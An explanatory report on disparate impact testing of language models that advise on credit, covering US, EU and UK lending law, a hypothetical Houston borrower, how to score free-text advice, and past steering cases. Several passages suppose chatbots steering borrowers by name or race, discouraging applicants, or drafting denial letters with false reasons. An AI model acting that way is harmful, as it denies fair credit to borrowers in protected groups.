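# Disparate impact testing for language models that advise on credit and lending

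## Lending discrimination and the part language models play in credit

Lending discrimination means worse treatment or worse outcomes for people seeking credit because of a trait such as race, sex, age or national origin. Lawyers call these traits protected characteristics because the law forbids lenders to discriminate on them. The harm may be a refusal, a higher interest rate, a smaller loan, or a loan officer's failure to mention a cheaper product. Lenders and regulators look for discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups and by sending out pairs of testers who differ only in a trait such as race.

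Borrowers and loan officers both use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Borrowers ask which loan to seek and whether they are likely to get it, while loan officers use the models to review documents and query underwriting results. Existing disparate impact tests apply fairly directly to a model that approves or refuses loans, because the lender keeps a record of each decision. They are harder to apply to a model that advises borrowers, because its output is prose that lenders may never see.

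### Disparate treatment, proxies and disparate impact

Suppose a mortgage lender has a $150,000 minimum for loans, and its loan officers waive it for white applicants but enforce it against Black applicants. This is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. It is disparate treatment even if the officers feel no hostility and sincerely think they are judging risk.

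If the minimum applied only in certain postcodes where most residents are Black, the rule would not mention race, but the postcode would be a proxy, a neutral fact that carries information about a protected characteristic. How the case is classified would then depend largely on how the lender chose those postcodes. If managers picked them because of who lives there, the postcode is a deliberate stand-in for race and the case is still one of disparate treatment. If a program picked them from old repayment data and nobody considered race, the case looks more like disparate impact.

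Disparate impact is any unjustified worse outcome for a protected group that results from a neutral rule, whatever the intent. It is clearest when a lender applies a minimum loan size everywhere and to everyone. Where homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sell for less, buyers there need smaller loans, so the rule turns away more Black applicants. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) points out that the categories overlap in practice, and that a tester can check a system both for direct use of race or its proxies and for the disparities that remain without them.

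Whether a disparity is "unjustified" is settled by argument, in three steps. The person who complains must first show a disparity and tie it to a particular policy. Say that 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants qualify in every other respect, and the minimum turns away 300 of the Black applicants and 120 of the white ones. The gap alone is not enough; the complainant has to show that the minimum caused it, for instance by running the same applications again without the minimum and seeing the gap close. The lender must then show that the policy serves a real business need. It might reply that a loan costs about the same to process whatever its size, so small loans lose money. Even if that is true, the complainant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another policy that serves the same need with a smaller disparity. Perhaps a flat processing fee and a minimum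 of $75,000 would cover the lender's costs while turning away only 60 Black applicants and 40 white ones. (All these figures are invented, and which US laws still allow the argument is itself in dispute.)

It can be hard to say what the "policy" is with a language model. For a lender's chatbot, an obvious candidate is the system prompt, the standing instructions the operator gives the model before the user's first message. An instruction to tell anyone with a credit score below 640 to "build credit first" is a neutral rule in the same sense as the minimum loan. A general assistant may have no instruction about mortgages. Its habits of advice come from training, and a complainant would have to identify them from its answers.

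### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people take money questions to AI range from about one in seven to about half, largely because pollsters asked different people different questions. Gallup polled 5,075 US adults in March and April 2026 and found that 18% of those who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*). Since three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, that is about 13 or 14% of all adults, not the 20% in the title of Morga's article on the same poll, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026). A June 2026 poll asked a looser question, with no time limit, and 26% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for personal finance questions (El Issa and Renter, *Americans Are Using Chatbots for Financial Advice*). *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and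 colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys that found a share of around half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 people for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that 16% were using AI for at least one personal finance task in April 2026.

Fewer figures are available on the use of AI for borrowing. In a survey by the consultancy PwC (2026) of 4,100 Americans who had recently taken out a home or car loan or planned to, 31% said they typically use AI assistants when researching loans, compared with 35% who use human advisers. Canada's housing agency, CMHC, found that 16% of recent mortgage customers who searched online had used AI for mortgage information. Among the FCA's respondents, at least one in five of those shopping for motor finance used AI, as did nearly half of the small minority seeking debt advice.

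Most of these people do not simply follow the advice. Fewer than a quarter of the FCA's respondents who used AI to shop for a financial product followed its suggestion, and most compared it with other sources. Of the chatbot users in El Issa and Renter's survey, 27% had acted on the advice at some point. But people with the least access to other help may rely on AI more. Gallup found that among Americans who had sought guidance, 21% of the financially stressed had used AI and 14% had used a professional adviser, compared with 15% and 60% of the financially fulfilled.

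### One borrower, from first question to denial letter

An imaginary home care worker in Houston earns $58,000 a year, rents, has saved $14,000 and has a credit score of 660. She asks a general-purpose AI assistant, "can I get a mortgage?"

A model may affect a consumer's loan in three settings, the first of which is a general assistant that she consults on her own. The model has only what she types and whatever the product remembers or can look up, though that can be a lot. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced that some US subscribers could link their bank accounts, which lets the model draw on balances, transactions and debts. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month already ask ChatGPT questions about money. Other users type in their financial details themselves, and 38% of the chatbot users in El Issa and Renter had shared a credit score.

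The reply might explain how lenders compare debts with income, estimate a price range, and tell her that she is within reach or that she should wait a year. At this point no lender is involved and no application exists. If she takes the answer as a no and never applies, she will not appear in any lender's records, and a test that starts from applications will miss her. It is also unclear who would be responsible for bad advice. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, warns that general-purpose tools could shape financial decisions without clear oversight. Only 40% of the FCA's respondents knew that they would have no formal route to redress if investment advice from such a tool went wrong.

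She next asks whether to choose a fixed or an adjustable rate, and whether to take a conventional mortgage or one with government insurance and a smaller deposit. Steering, which means guiding people towards different products, prices or places because of a protected characteristic, can occur here. Samad and colleagues asked seven models to recommend zip codes to home buyers of different stated races, and found geographical steering in some of the models. A test for steering between loans could use the same design, with mortgage products in place of zip codes.

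The borrower may by now have moved into the second setting, a chatbot that belongs to a lender or a comparison site. Intuit runs its comparison service Credit Karma as an app inside ChatGPT, where it shows members cards and loans that they have a better chance of getting. The mortgage lender Newrez (2026) also offers an assistant in ChatGPT, which answers from the company's own underwriting guidelines and passes the borrower to a loan officer when she is ready. The answers now come from a company that sells loans or referrals and controls the instructions and documents that shape them. Sorting offers by the chance of approval is convenient for her, but if past approvals were skewed against a group, the offers its members see can be skewed too. She may not notice the change of setting, because it all happens in the same chat window. OpenAI describes plans for users to go from a card recommendation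 to their approval odds to a submitted application.

The next step is prequalification, a rough estimate of what she could borrow, made before she formally applies. A chatbot can produce one from her stated income and debts, and so can a loan officer using a model, which is the third setting. National Mortgage Professional's *Addy AI Launches ChatGPT App For Mortgage Pre-Underwriting* (2026) describes an app that reviews borrowers' documents and helps loan officers with this step. Once she applies, a model can pull figures from her payslips, flag missing papers and draft requests for more. Discrimination can occur here even if no one is refused. If the model flags irregular but genuine income more often for one group, people in that group are asked for more paperwork, and some will give up.

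Language models can also be involved in deciding and pricing loans. In March 2026 the lender Better.com connected its underwriting system, Tinman, to ChatGPT so that loan officers can ask about decisions, conditions and pricing in conversation. The median time to an underwriting result is about two and a half minutes, compared with some 21 days traditionally, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Better.com Launches Conversational Mortgage Credit Engine In ChatGPT* (2026). In a system like this, the credit engine may make the decision while the language model only relays questions and results. A lender could also give a language model the whole file and ask it to approve or refuse the loan. A tester has to find out which design the lender uses, because the two can fail in different places.

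Evidence on how widely lenders use language models is incomplete. In a lender's survey of some 250 brokers, reported in National Mortgage News' *Mortgage brokers embrace AI but seek better tools, training*, 55% said they use AI regularly. Banks appear more cautious. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the US regulator of national banks, describes banks using generative AI mainly for productivity and customer service, with human oversight. The regulator added that banks may extend generative AI to "material financial decisions".

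If the lender turns her down, US law requires it to give her an adverse action notice that states the specific main reasons or offers to provide them. A model could draft that letter from her file in seconds, but it might give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. Federal regulators had already said, when they issued the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), that creditors had to give accurate and specific reasons and that the complexity of their technology was no defence. She may well paste the letter into the general assistant and ask what to do next, which returns her to the first setting with a refusal on her record.

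### How a model produces an answer, and why advice is hard to score

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given all the text so far, including the system prompt and the user's question, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Later choices depend on earlier ones, so an early choice can change the whole answer. If a sentence begins "Your best option is probably", the next few tokens may name a government-insured loan or a conventional one, and the paragraphs that follow will justify whichever was named.

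Randomness in how a language model generates text is the main reason the same question can get different answers. Operators can reduce this randomness, though small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic may still change the answer when two options are nearly tied. People using a consumer chatbot generally can't adjust it. Rewording the question, or leaving something in the product's memory of earlier chats, changes the calculation itself.

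This variation seriously complicates testing for discrimination. Suppose a model recommends the conventional loan 60% of the time and the insured loan 40% of the time, whoever asks. Two runs of the same prompt will give different answers with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. This rate is the model's noise floor. A tester who sent one prompt from "Emily" and one from "Lakisha" would see a difference almost half the time, even if the model ignored names completely. Repeating the prompts helps, and Samad and colleagues ran each combination of race, city and prompt 20 times. But even with 20 runs for each name, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more recommendations about two times in five.

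A tester can count loan decisions because the lender either approves or denies each application, and sets a rate if it approves. Advice in free text has no single outcome to count. Two replies to the Houston borrower might recommend the same mortgage, but one might begin by telling her she is in good shape and the other might begin with four paragraphs on foreclosure. A tally of recommended products would record no difference between them. The replies might also list the same three products in a different order, or one might leave out a grant for first-time buyers.

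Researchers have scored models' answers in different ways, each with drawbacks. Samad and colleagues had each model return exactly five zip codes, which makes the answers easy to count but less like ordinary conversation. Choukhmane and colleagues let the model answer freely, then used a second model to convert its prose into figures for saving and investment. This keeps the conversation natural, but the second model may be biased. If it treats a cautious sentence as more negative when the text mentions a woman, part of the measured gap comes from the scoring. OpenAI had more than 50 finance professionals help evaluate its assistant, and reports an average score of 79 out of 100 for the default model. A model could reach that average quality score while serving one group much worse than another.

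Testers must also decide what counts as a good result. Loan applicants nearly always want approval, so a tester can treat approval as the favourable outcome and compare approval rates across groups. Advice such as "Wait a year and pay down your card first" is harder to classify. It could save one borrower from default but lead another, with the same credit score and a steadier job, to miss out on a home she could have afforded.

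## The law that applies to a model's credit advice

A chatbot's advice to the Houston borrower to wait a year may be unlawful in some circumstances. The US laws that apply depend on who runs the chatbot, whether she wants a home loan or some other credit, and which state she lives in. Two federal statutes matter most, and since July 2026 the main regulator of one of them has said that the statute does not cover disparate impact.

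### What the two federal statutes cover

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants in any aspect of a credit transaction. It applies to every kind of credit, including credit cards, car loans, mortgages and business loans. The act at first banned discrimination based only on sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the use of rights under federal consumer credit law. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over from the Federal Reserve in 2011.

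The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. It prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin and familial status, which mostly means having children at home. Unlike ECOA, it does not cover age, marital status or public assistance. A mortgage lender has to obey both statutes. A chatbot that gave worse mortgage advice to disabled customers would raise a problem under the Fair Housing Act but not ECOA, while worse advice to divorced customers would raise one only under ECOA.

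The Fair Housing Act protects "any person", not only applicants as ECOA does, which matters for people who ask a chatbot one question and never apply. Under regulations of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), a lender may not give someone inaccurate or different information about home loans because of a protected characteristic. This rule was written long before chatbots, but it describes what a biased chatbot might do.

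### Who counts as a creditor

A lender is a creditor and must comply with ECOA even when software talks to its customers. When Newrez's assistant answers a question about underwriting, the answer is a statement by Newrez. A company that only supplies the underlying text generator is not normally a creditor, because Regulation B defines a creditor as someone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business, including setting the terms. A supplier whose model approves or prices loans is more likely to qualify. Even then, it is liable for another creditor's violation only if it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before it became involved.

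Regulation B also has a wider definition of creditor, which covers people who regularly refer applicants or prospective applicants to creditors, or who select creditors for them to approach. These people count as creditors only under the general ban on discrimination and the ban on discouragement, so they don't owe anyone an adverse action notice, for example. The official commentary mentions real estate brokers, car dealers and home builders. A comparison site such as Credit Karma, which matches its members with lenders, fits the wording easily, whether it offers the service on its own site or inside ChatGPT. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that rewrote other parts of the regulation, left both definitions unchanged.

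A comparison site might argue that the wider definition goes beyond the statute. The Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). But ECOA itself defines a creditor to include anyone who regularly arranges for credit, so the argument may fail.

The definitions are hardest to apply to general assistants. If the Houston borrower asks only whether she could get a mortgage, and the assistant explains debt ratios and tells her to wait, neither definition fits because it hasn't referred her to anyone. That is true even if it would have answered a white user differently. If she asks which lenders to try and it names three, then under a literal reading the operator has selected creditors for her, and doing this for thousands of users a day would count as doing it regularly. But the businesses in the commentary take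 applications and pass them on, and nobody treats a newspaper that ranks lenders as a creditor.

Before treating a chatbot's developer as a creditor, a court would probably look for more than a list of lenders, such as a referral fee, a link to an application or an estimate of the user's chances with a particular lender. The question seems to be untested, so this is a guess. If it is right, OpenAI's plan to take users from a card recommendation to a submitted application would make it a creditor under the rules against discrimination and discouragement, while its ordinary answers about mortgages would remain outside ECOA.

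The Fair Housing Act's lending section applies to businesses that make or buy home loans, provide other finance for homes, or sell, broker or appraise homes, whether or not they are "creditors". The operator of a general assistant does none of these things. The section on sales and rentals is not limited to particular businesses, so it might cover an assistant that sent home buyers to different zip codes by race, as some models did in tests by Samad and colleagues. It probably would not cover advice about loans alone.

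### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The CFPB deleted that sentence and the commentary explaining it, and added a sentence stating that ECOA provides for no such test. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) counts this as one of three main changes, all effective July 21, 2026. The others are a narrower ban on discouragement and tight limits on special purpose credit programmes, in which for-profit lenders offer loans to groups that would otherwise go without.

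A neutral criterion can still break the law if it is a deliberate proxy. Under the new commentary, lenders remain liable for proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A lender that limits a rule to certain postcodes because of the residents' race therefore still violates ECOA. If the lender derived the list of postcodes from old repayment data instead, it does not violate ECOA on the Bureau's reading, no matter how large the racial gap or how weak the business reason.

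An intermediate case is a lender that learns through testing that its postcode rule works as a stand-in for race, and keeps the rule. A complainant could rely on the word "applied", since the lender now applies the rule knowing its effect. But in constitutional cases, US courts distinguish between acting because of a harm to a group and acting in spite of it. If they make the same distinction here, knowing about the disparity will not prove intent, although it would hurt the lender's defence.

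This gives lenders a reason not to test. Regulation B partly offsets it with a privilege for self-tests, which keeps the results from regulators and applicants if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. The privilege covers only tests that create information a lender can't get from its loan files. A lender that sends paired prompts to its own chatbot seems to qualify, but one that recalculates approval rates from old applications does not. The 2026 rule removed a reference to prospective applicants from this provision. State attorneys general warned that prospective applicants could now obtain the results and use them against a lender, which would discourage testing. The Bureau said it intended no substantive change.

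Lenders also asked the Bureau to confirm that they may continue to estimate applicants' race from other data to check their own outcomes. The Bureau declined because, it said, the guidance needed would be too detailed for a regulation. It also left the courts to decide whether a statistical disparity can by itself establish disparate treatment.

### The argument over the wording of the statute

The Bureau bases its argument on the text of ECOA, which it interprets using a Supreme Court decision on housing. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. It reasoned that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as people's motives, and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful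 to refuse to sell or rent a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race, and a home can become unavailable without anybody intending it. Employment law has a similar phrase, "otherwise adversely affect". ECOA forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other characteristics, and the Bureau concluded that those words do not refer to consequences.

The lending section of the Fair Housing Act weakens this argument. Much like ECOA, it forbids businesses to "discriminate" and has no phrase about consequences, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact.

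The Bureau answers that the Court relied on neighbouring text in the same section, which exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless unless neutral factors could lead to liability. ECOA's exemptions instead allow a creditor, for instance, to ask about marital status for certain purposes or to use age in a properly validated scoring system. Without an exemption, these practices would be disparate treatment, so the exemptions are not evidence that Congress had disparate impact in mind.

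Critics point out that the Supreme Court had created the disparate impact doctrine in an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), three years before Congress passed ECOA. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a creditor's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into Regulation B the following year. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed by the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs, adds that Congress turned down bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have confined ECOA to intentional discrimination. The plaintiffs also argue that the phrase "on the basis of" refers to effects, because the Court used it that way in *Griggs*.

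Opponents of the rule also cited the section on punitive damages, where courts must consider how far a violation was intentional, as a sign that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replied that intention ranges from recklessness to a settled purpose, and that Congress may have been referring only to that range.

The legislative history is the critics' strongest argument. The Bureau accepts that the committee reports support them but gives the reports less weight than the statute. The argument from "on the basis of" is weaker, since lawyers routinely use those words for intentional discrimination. The plaintiffs are not quite fair when they accuse the Bureau of refusing to consider ECOA's purpose. The Bureau called the question unnecessary but still answered it, arguing that fear of disparate impact claims could deter lenders from policies that would widen access to credit.

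Appeal courts have hardly examined whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. The Ninth Circuit accepted such claims in 1982, and the Fifth Circuit did so in a 1987 decision that the Supreme Court vacated on other grounds. Two other appeal courts have assumed that ECOA allows them without deciding the question. One consumer group told the Bureau that no court had held otherwise. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, and its recent preference for statutory text over committee reports probably favours the Bureau.

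Two lawsuits ask courts to strike down the rule. The NFHA plaintiffs sued in Washington on May 27, 2026. They include two fair-lending consultancies that say they have lost work. Besides their argument about the statute, the plaintiffs object that the public had only 32 days to comment, over Thanksgiving, and argue that the Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully. The Bureau had already defended the comment period by pointing to the roughly 64,500 comments it received, most of them from opponents.

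The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. They are represented by the Legal Defense Fund and NCLC, a consumer law group. According to NCLC's statement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), they are challenging all three of the main changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the suit as widening an ongoing legal battle. No ruling in the October case had been reported by early December 2026.

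The rule does not stop a borrower from bringing a disparate impact claim under ECOA and asking a judge to disagree with the Bureau. But ECOA also protects creditors who act in good faith in line with an official regulation, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. A lender sued over a neutral policy it followed in August 2026 could raise that defence however the two lawsuits are decided.

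### When an answer counts as discouragement

The ban on discouragement matters for chatbots because much of their advice comes before anyone applies. The old wording covered any statement that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying for credit. The new wording covers only statements directed at applicants or prospective applicants, and only when the creditor knows, or has reason to know, that the statement would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic.

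Parts of this test fit chatbots well. The CFPB limited "statements" to words and images, which excludes business practices such as where a lender opens branches, but a chatbot's output consists entirely of words and images. A chatbot's reply to a customer is also clearly directed at her. Two of the Bureau's examples of unlawful discouragement apply to chatbots almost unchanged. One is telling a man who has said he is retired not to bother applying. The other is using interview scripts that discourage applications on a prohibited basis, since a system prompt is much like an interview script.

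Knowledge is harder to establish because lenders do not read their chatbots' replies before customers do, so a lender could claim not to have known about any one of them. The words "should know" weaken that defence, especially if complaints or the lender's own tests had revealed a pattern. Some trade groups asked the CFPB to drop those words, and it refused. So the test is not really one of intent, although the CFPB summarises the new rule on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page as focusing on "statements of intent to discriminate".

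The biggest gap is unequal encouragement. Suppose a lender's chatbot tells "Emily" that she is in good shape and should apply, but suggests that "Lakisha", who has the same finances, read up on budgeting first. Neither reply mentions race. Lakisha never sees what Emily was told and has no reason to think race played a part, so the reply she received probably isn't discouragement. The Bureau lists encouragement to improve one's financial literacy among the statements it permits. It also says that encouraging one group cannot discourage people who were not meant to receive the message. Critics objected that a lender could then put up a sign reading "Whites encouraged to apply". The commentary still forbids statements to the general public that express a discriminatory preference. That should cover the sign, but it would not cover a private chat.

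Lakisha might instead claim disparate treatment, if she could show that her name caused the difference. But ECOA protects applicants, and someone a chatbot talked out of applying may not be one. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that Regulation B could protect prospective applicants, but that case was about the discouragement rule. If Lakisha wanted a mortgage, she would not face this problem under the Fair Housing Act, which requires only that she be a "person". It is also unclear whether a lender has "treated" her differently because of race when its model reacted to her name and nobody at the company wanted it to.

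The Bureau acknowledged that some people who would otherwise have applied for credit may not do so under its narrower rule. It argued that lenders' new freedom to encourage particular groups to apply may partly make up for this.

### Why disparate impact survives for home loans

People can still bring disparate impact claims over home loans because the Supreme Court recognised them in *Inclusive Communities*, and an agency can't overrule the Court's reading of a statute. In that case, a non-profit group complained that Texas had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mainly Black inner-city areas of Dallas and too few in white suburbs. The Court allowed such claims by five votes to four, but it required a complainant to identify a policy and show that it caused the disparity.

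If the disparity comes from the model's training and not from its system prompt, the lender would argue that a tendency across varying answers is not a policy. A complainant could reply that the policy was the decision to deploy this model to customers with these instructions, and could try to show that another model or prompt reduces the disparity.

HUD set out a standard procedure for disparate impact claims in 2013, similar to the three-step argument over the minimum loan size. In 2020 it adopted a version less favourable to complainants, which a court blocked before it took effect, and in 2023 it restored the original. In January 2026 it proposed deleting the procedure and leaving the matter to judges, with public comments due by February 13 (HUD, 2026). HUD maintains that the deletion would not affect anyone's rights. That is correct in that borrowers could still sue, but they would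 have to rely on case law that varies between courts.

They may also have to sue without much federal help. HUD's proposal and the CFPB's rule both follow an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority. It also directed HUD, the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission, which can enforce ECOA against many non-bank lenders, to review those already pending.

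### State law

Many states have their own civil rights laws that cover lending. On September 17, 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which states that disparate impact remains enforceable. The guidance argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite statutes by order or regulation, and it lists securing a loan among the opportunities that civil rights laws protect. It creates no new duties, but lenders can use it to see where an official is likely to bring a case. Texas is not among the 14 states, so the Houston borrower would have to rely mainly on the Fair Housing Act.

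California's housing law, which covers home loans, already recognises discriminatory effects. New Jersey, which did not sign the guidance, has gone further by writing its own disparate impact rule. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association has asked a federal court to strike the rule down. The association argues that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

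The CFPB raised a similar worry when it dropped the effects test, saying that lenders anxious about disparities may start balancing outcomes by race. Opponents replied that the Bureau had given no example of a lender doing so, and that lending to one person doesn't exclude another, as admitting someone to a university does. Much depends on how a lender responds to a disparity. Dropping a minimum loan size for everybody, because a fee would cover the same costs, doesn't treat anyone differently by race, but setting separate credit-score cut-offs for Black and white customers would be disparate treatment under any of these laws.

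Colorado took a different approach in its 2024 artificial intelligence act, which required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including decisions on loans. The duty covered systems that make such a decision or are a substantial factor in one, so it applied more clearly to underwriting models than to chatbots that explain mortgages. In August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026 so they could try again. The 2024 text may therefore not reflect a Colorado lender's current duties to its customers.

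### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act classes systems intended to assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud. Suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, keep technical records and provide for human oversight. Before using one for credit scoring, a lender must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a chatbot that estimates a customer's chance of approval may well be high-risk, while one that explains how mortgages work is not. A lender that turns a general-purpose model into a credit assessor takes on the supplier's duties. The Act as passed applied these duties from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

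In Great Britain the Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact. A service provider discriminates indirectly if it applies a neutral practice that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and it cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants need not explain why the practice disadvantages their group, which helps them when the practice relies on an opaque model. The Act covers anyone who provides a service to the public, paid or free, not only creditors. A general assistant appears to be such a service, so its operator could face a claim in Britain over loan advice that US lending law would not cover.

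### Three answers compared

The table below applies these laws to three answers from a mortgage lender's own chatbot. It omits the EU's AI Act, which regulates how companies build and use a system rather than single answers. Most of the US entries would not apply to a general assistant that gave the same answers, because its operator is probably neither a creditor nor a mortgage business.

| Law | Steering: "Lakisha" is pointed to a costlier loan than "Emily", who has the same finances | Discouraging: a customer who mentions being retired is told not to bother applying | Neutral: everyone with a credit score below 640 is told to build credit first, and more Black than white customers hear it |
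|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B, since July 21, 2026 | Disparate treatment if the name caused the difference, though she may need to have applied | Unlawful, and almost identical to one of the Bureau's examples | Lawful on the Bureau's reading, unless the lender chose the cut-off in order to exclude a group |
| Fair Housing Act | Disparate treatment if the name caused the difference, whether or not she applied | Not covered, because age is not a protected characteristic | Open to challenge if the cut-off caused the gap and the lender cannot justify it, or if a less discriminatory alternative exists |
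| State laws that recognise disparate impact | Generally unlawful | Depends on whether the state protects age in lending | Open to challenge, on terms that vary by state |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Direct race discrimination if the name caused the difference | Probably lawful, because financial services may take age into account if any assessment of risk rests on relevant information | Indirect discrimination, unless the cut-off is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |

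## Enforcement cases and evidence of discrimination by proxy

Most US lending cases concern the behaviour of loan officers and brokers, such as which loans they mentioned, what they charged, and whose applications they found suspicious. A chatbot can now do much of this work. Nearly all the cases below ended in settlements, without a court testing the allegations at trial, although the agencies usually had the lender's own loan files when they made the allegations.

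### Steering into costlier loans

Countrywide, one of the biggest mortgage lenders of the housing boom, agreed in December 2011 to pay $335 million to settle claims of lending discrimination. The Department of Justice alleged in *Justice Department Reaches $335 Million Settlement to Resolve Allegations of Lending Discrimination* that the company had charged over 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers more than comparable white borrowers between 2004 and 2008. It also alleged that Countrywide had placed thousands of Black and Hispanic borrowers who qualified for prime loans in more expensive subprime loans, which are meant for people with weak credit. The department had never before won compensation for this practice, known as steering.

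The evidence came from data on more than 2.5 million loans. *Assistant Attorney General Thomas E. Perez Speaks at the Countrywide Financial Corporation* reports that the odds of getting a subprime loan were more than twice as high for Black and Hispanic borrowers as for similar white borrowers. More than 10,000 people ended up in the wrong loan and paid an average of tens of thousands of dollars extra. Perez, who ran the department's civil rights division, called it "discrimination with a smile" because the borrowers were pleased to have a loan at all and didn't know they could have had a better one.

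The case against Wells Fargo, filed and settled seven months later, shows how steering worked from day to day. Most of the detail comes from the complaint, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wells Fargo Bank, NA* (2012). The bank's branches had separate prime and subprime loan officers. In 2004 and 2005, a subprime officer earned between 0.95% and 1.8% of the loan amount for making a subprime loan, but only 0.5% for referring a customer to the prime division. On a $200,000 loan, that is $1,900 to $3,600 compared with $1,000.

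Wells Fargo had a checklist, the A-Paper Filter, that was supposed to send every customer who qualified for a prime loan to the prime division. But subprime loan officers filled it in, and they could understate a customer's income or leave out savings. They could also persuade the customer to skip the proof of income, which exempted the loan from the filter. The bank automated the checklist for about 15 months. Its audits then showed far fewer errors, but only because they no longer covered whether the reason given for a subprime loan, often "borrower choice", was true.

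The department compared borrowers' odds of getting a subprime loan before and after it allowed for credit history, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and debt relative to income:

| Borrowers and sales channel | Odds compared with white borrowers | Odds compared with similar white borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Black, through brokers | 8.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Black, through the bank's own staff | 5.6 times | 2.0 times |
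| Hispanic, through brokers | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Hispanic, through the bank's own staff | 2.4 times | 1.3 times |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so reading them as percentages exaggerates differences. If 10% of comparable white borrowers got subprime loans through brokers, odds 2.9 times as high would mean about 24% of Black borrowers did, not 29%. Differences in risk account for much of the gap between Black and white borrowers, though they may account for less than the table suggests. If officers understated customers' incomes to get past the filter, those customers look riskier in the data than they were, and controlling for risk hides part of the steering.

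Wells Fargo paid $184.25 million in compensation, including $129.25 million for people it had steered, and another $50 million for down payments in the areas hit hardest, as Perez (2013) reported in *The Attorney General's 2012 Annual Report to Congress*. Some accounts give a total of $175 million, including the down payment money, because the Department of Justice first announced $125 million in compensation, for brokers' customers only, in *Cleveland one of eight areas to get money in wells fargo settlement* (2012). The case included an 80-year-old Black woman near Baltimore with a credit score of 714, who learned that her loan was subprime when the interest rate jumped after two years.

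A chatbot run by a lender or a comparison site could repeat almost all of this. The model earns no commission, but its operator may earn more from some products, and a system prompt can tell the model to present those first. The chatbot could also steer people by omitting options. Wells Fargo did not require brokers to tell customers about every loan they qualified for, and a chatbot does the same thing if it mentions only the government-insured loan to one customer and both loans to another. The filter's problem could also arise in tools for loan officers, since a model that reviews a file can check only what someone has put in it.

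Both cases rested on records of completed loans. The CFPB also used testers in its 2016 case against BancorpSouth, but that was unusual. If a general assistant steers a customer toward a loan, the lender's file will show only that she asked for the loan she got, so the steering will again look like "borrower choice."

### Discretionary pricing

Ally, one of the largest US car lenders, bought loan contracts from more than 12,000 dealers. Its own model set a minimum interest rate for each customer based on risk. The dealer could then add up to 2.5 percentage points, or up to 2 points on longer loans and loans to customers with the weakest credit. Ally shared the extra interest with the dealer.

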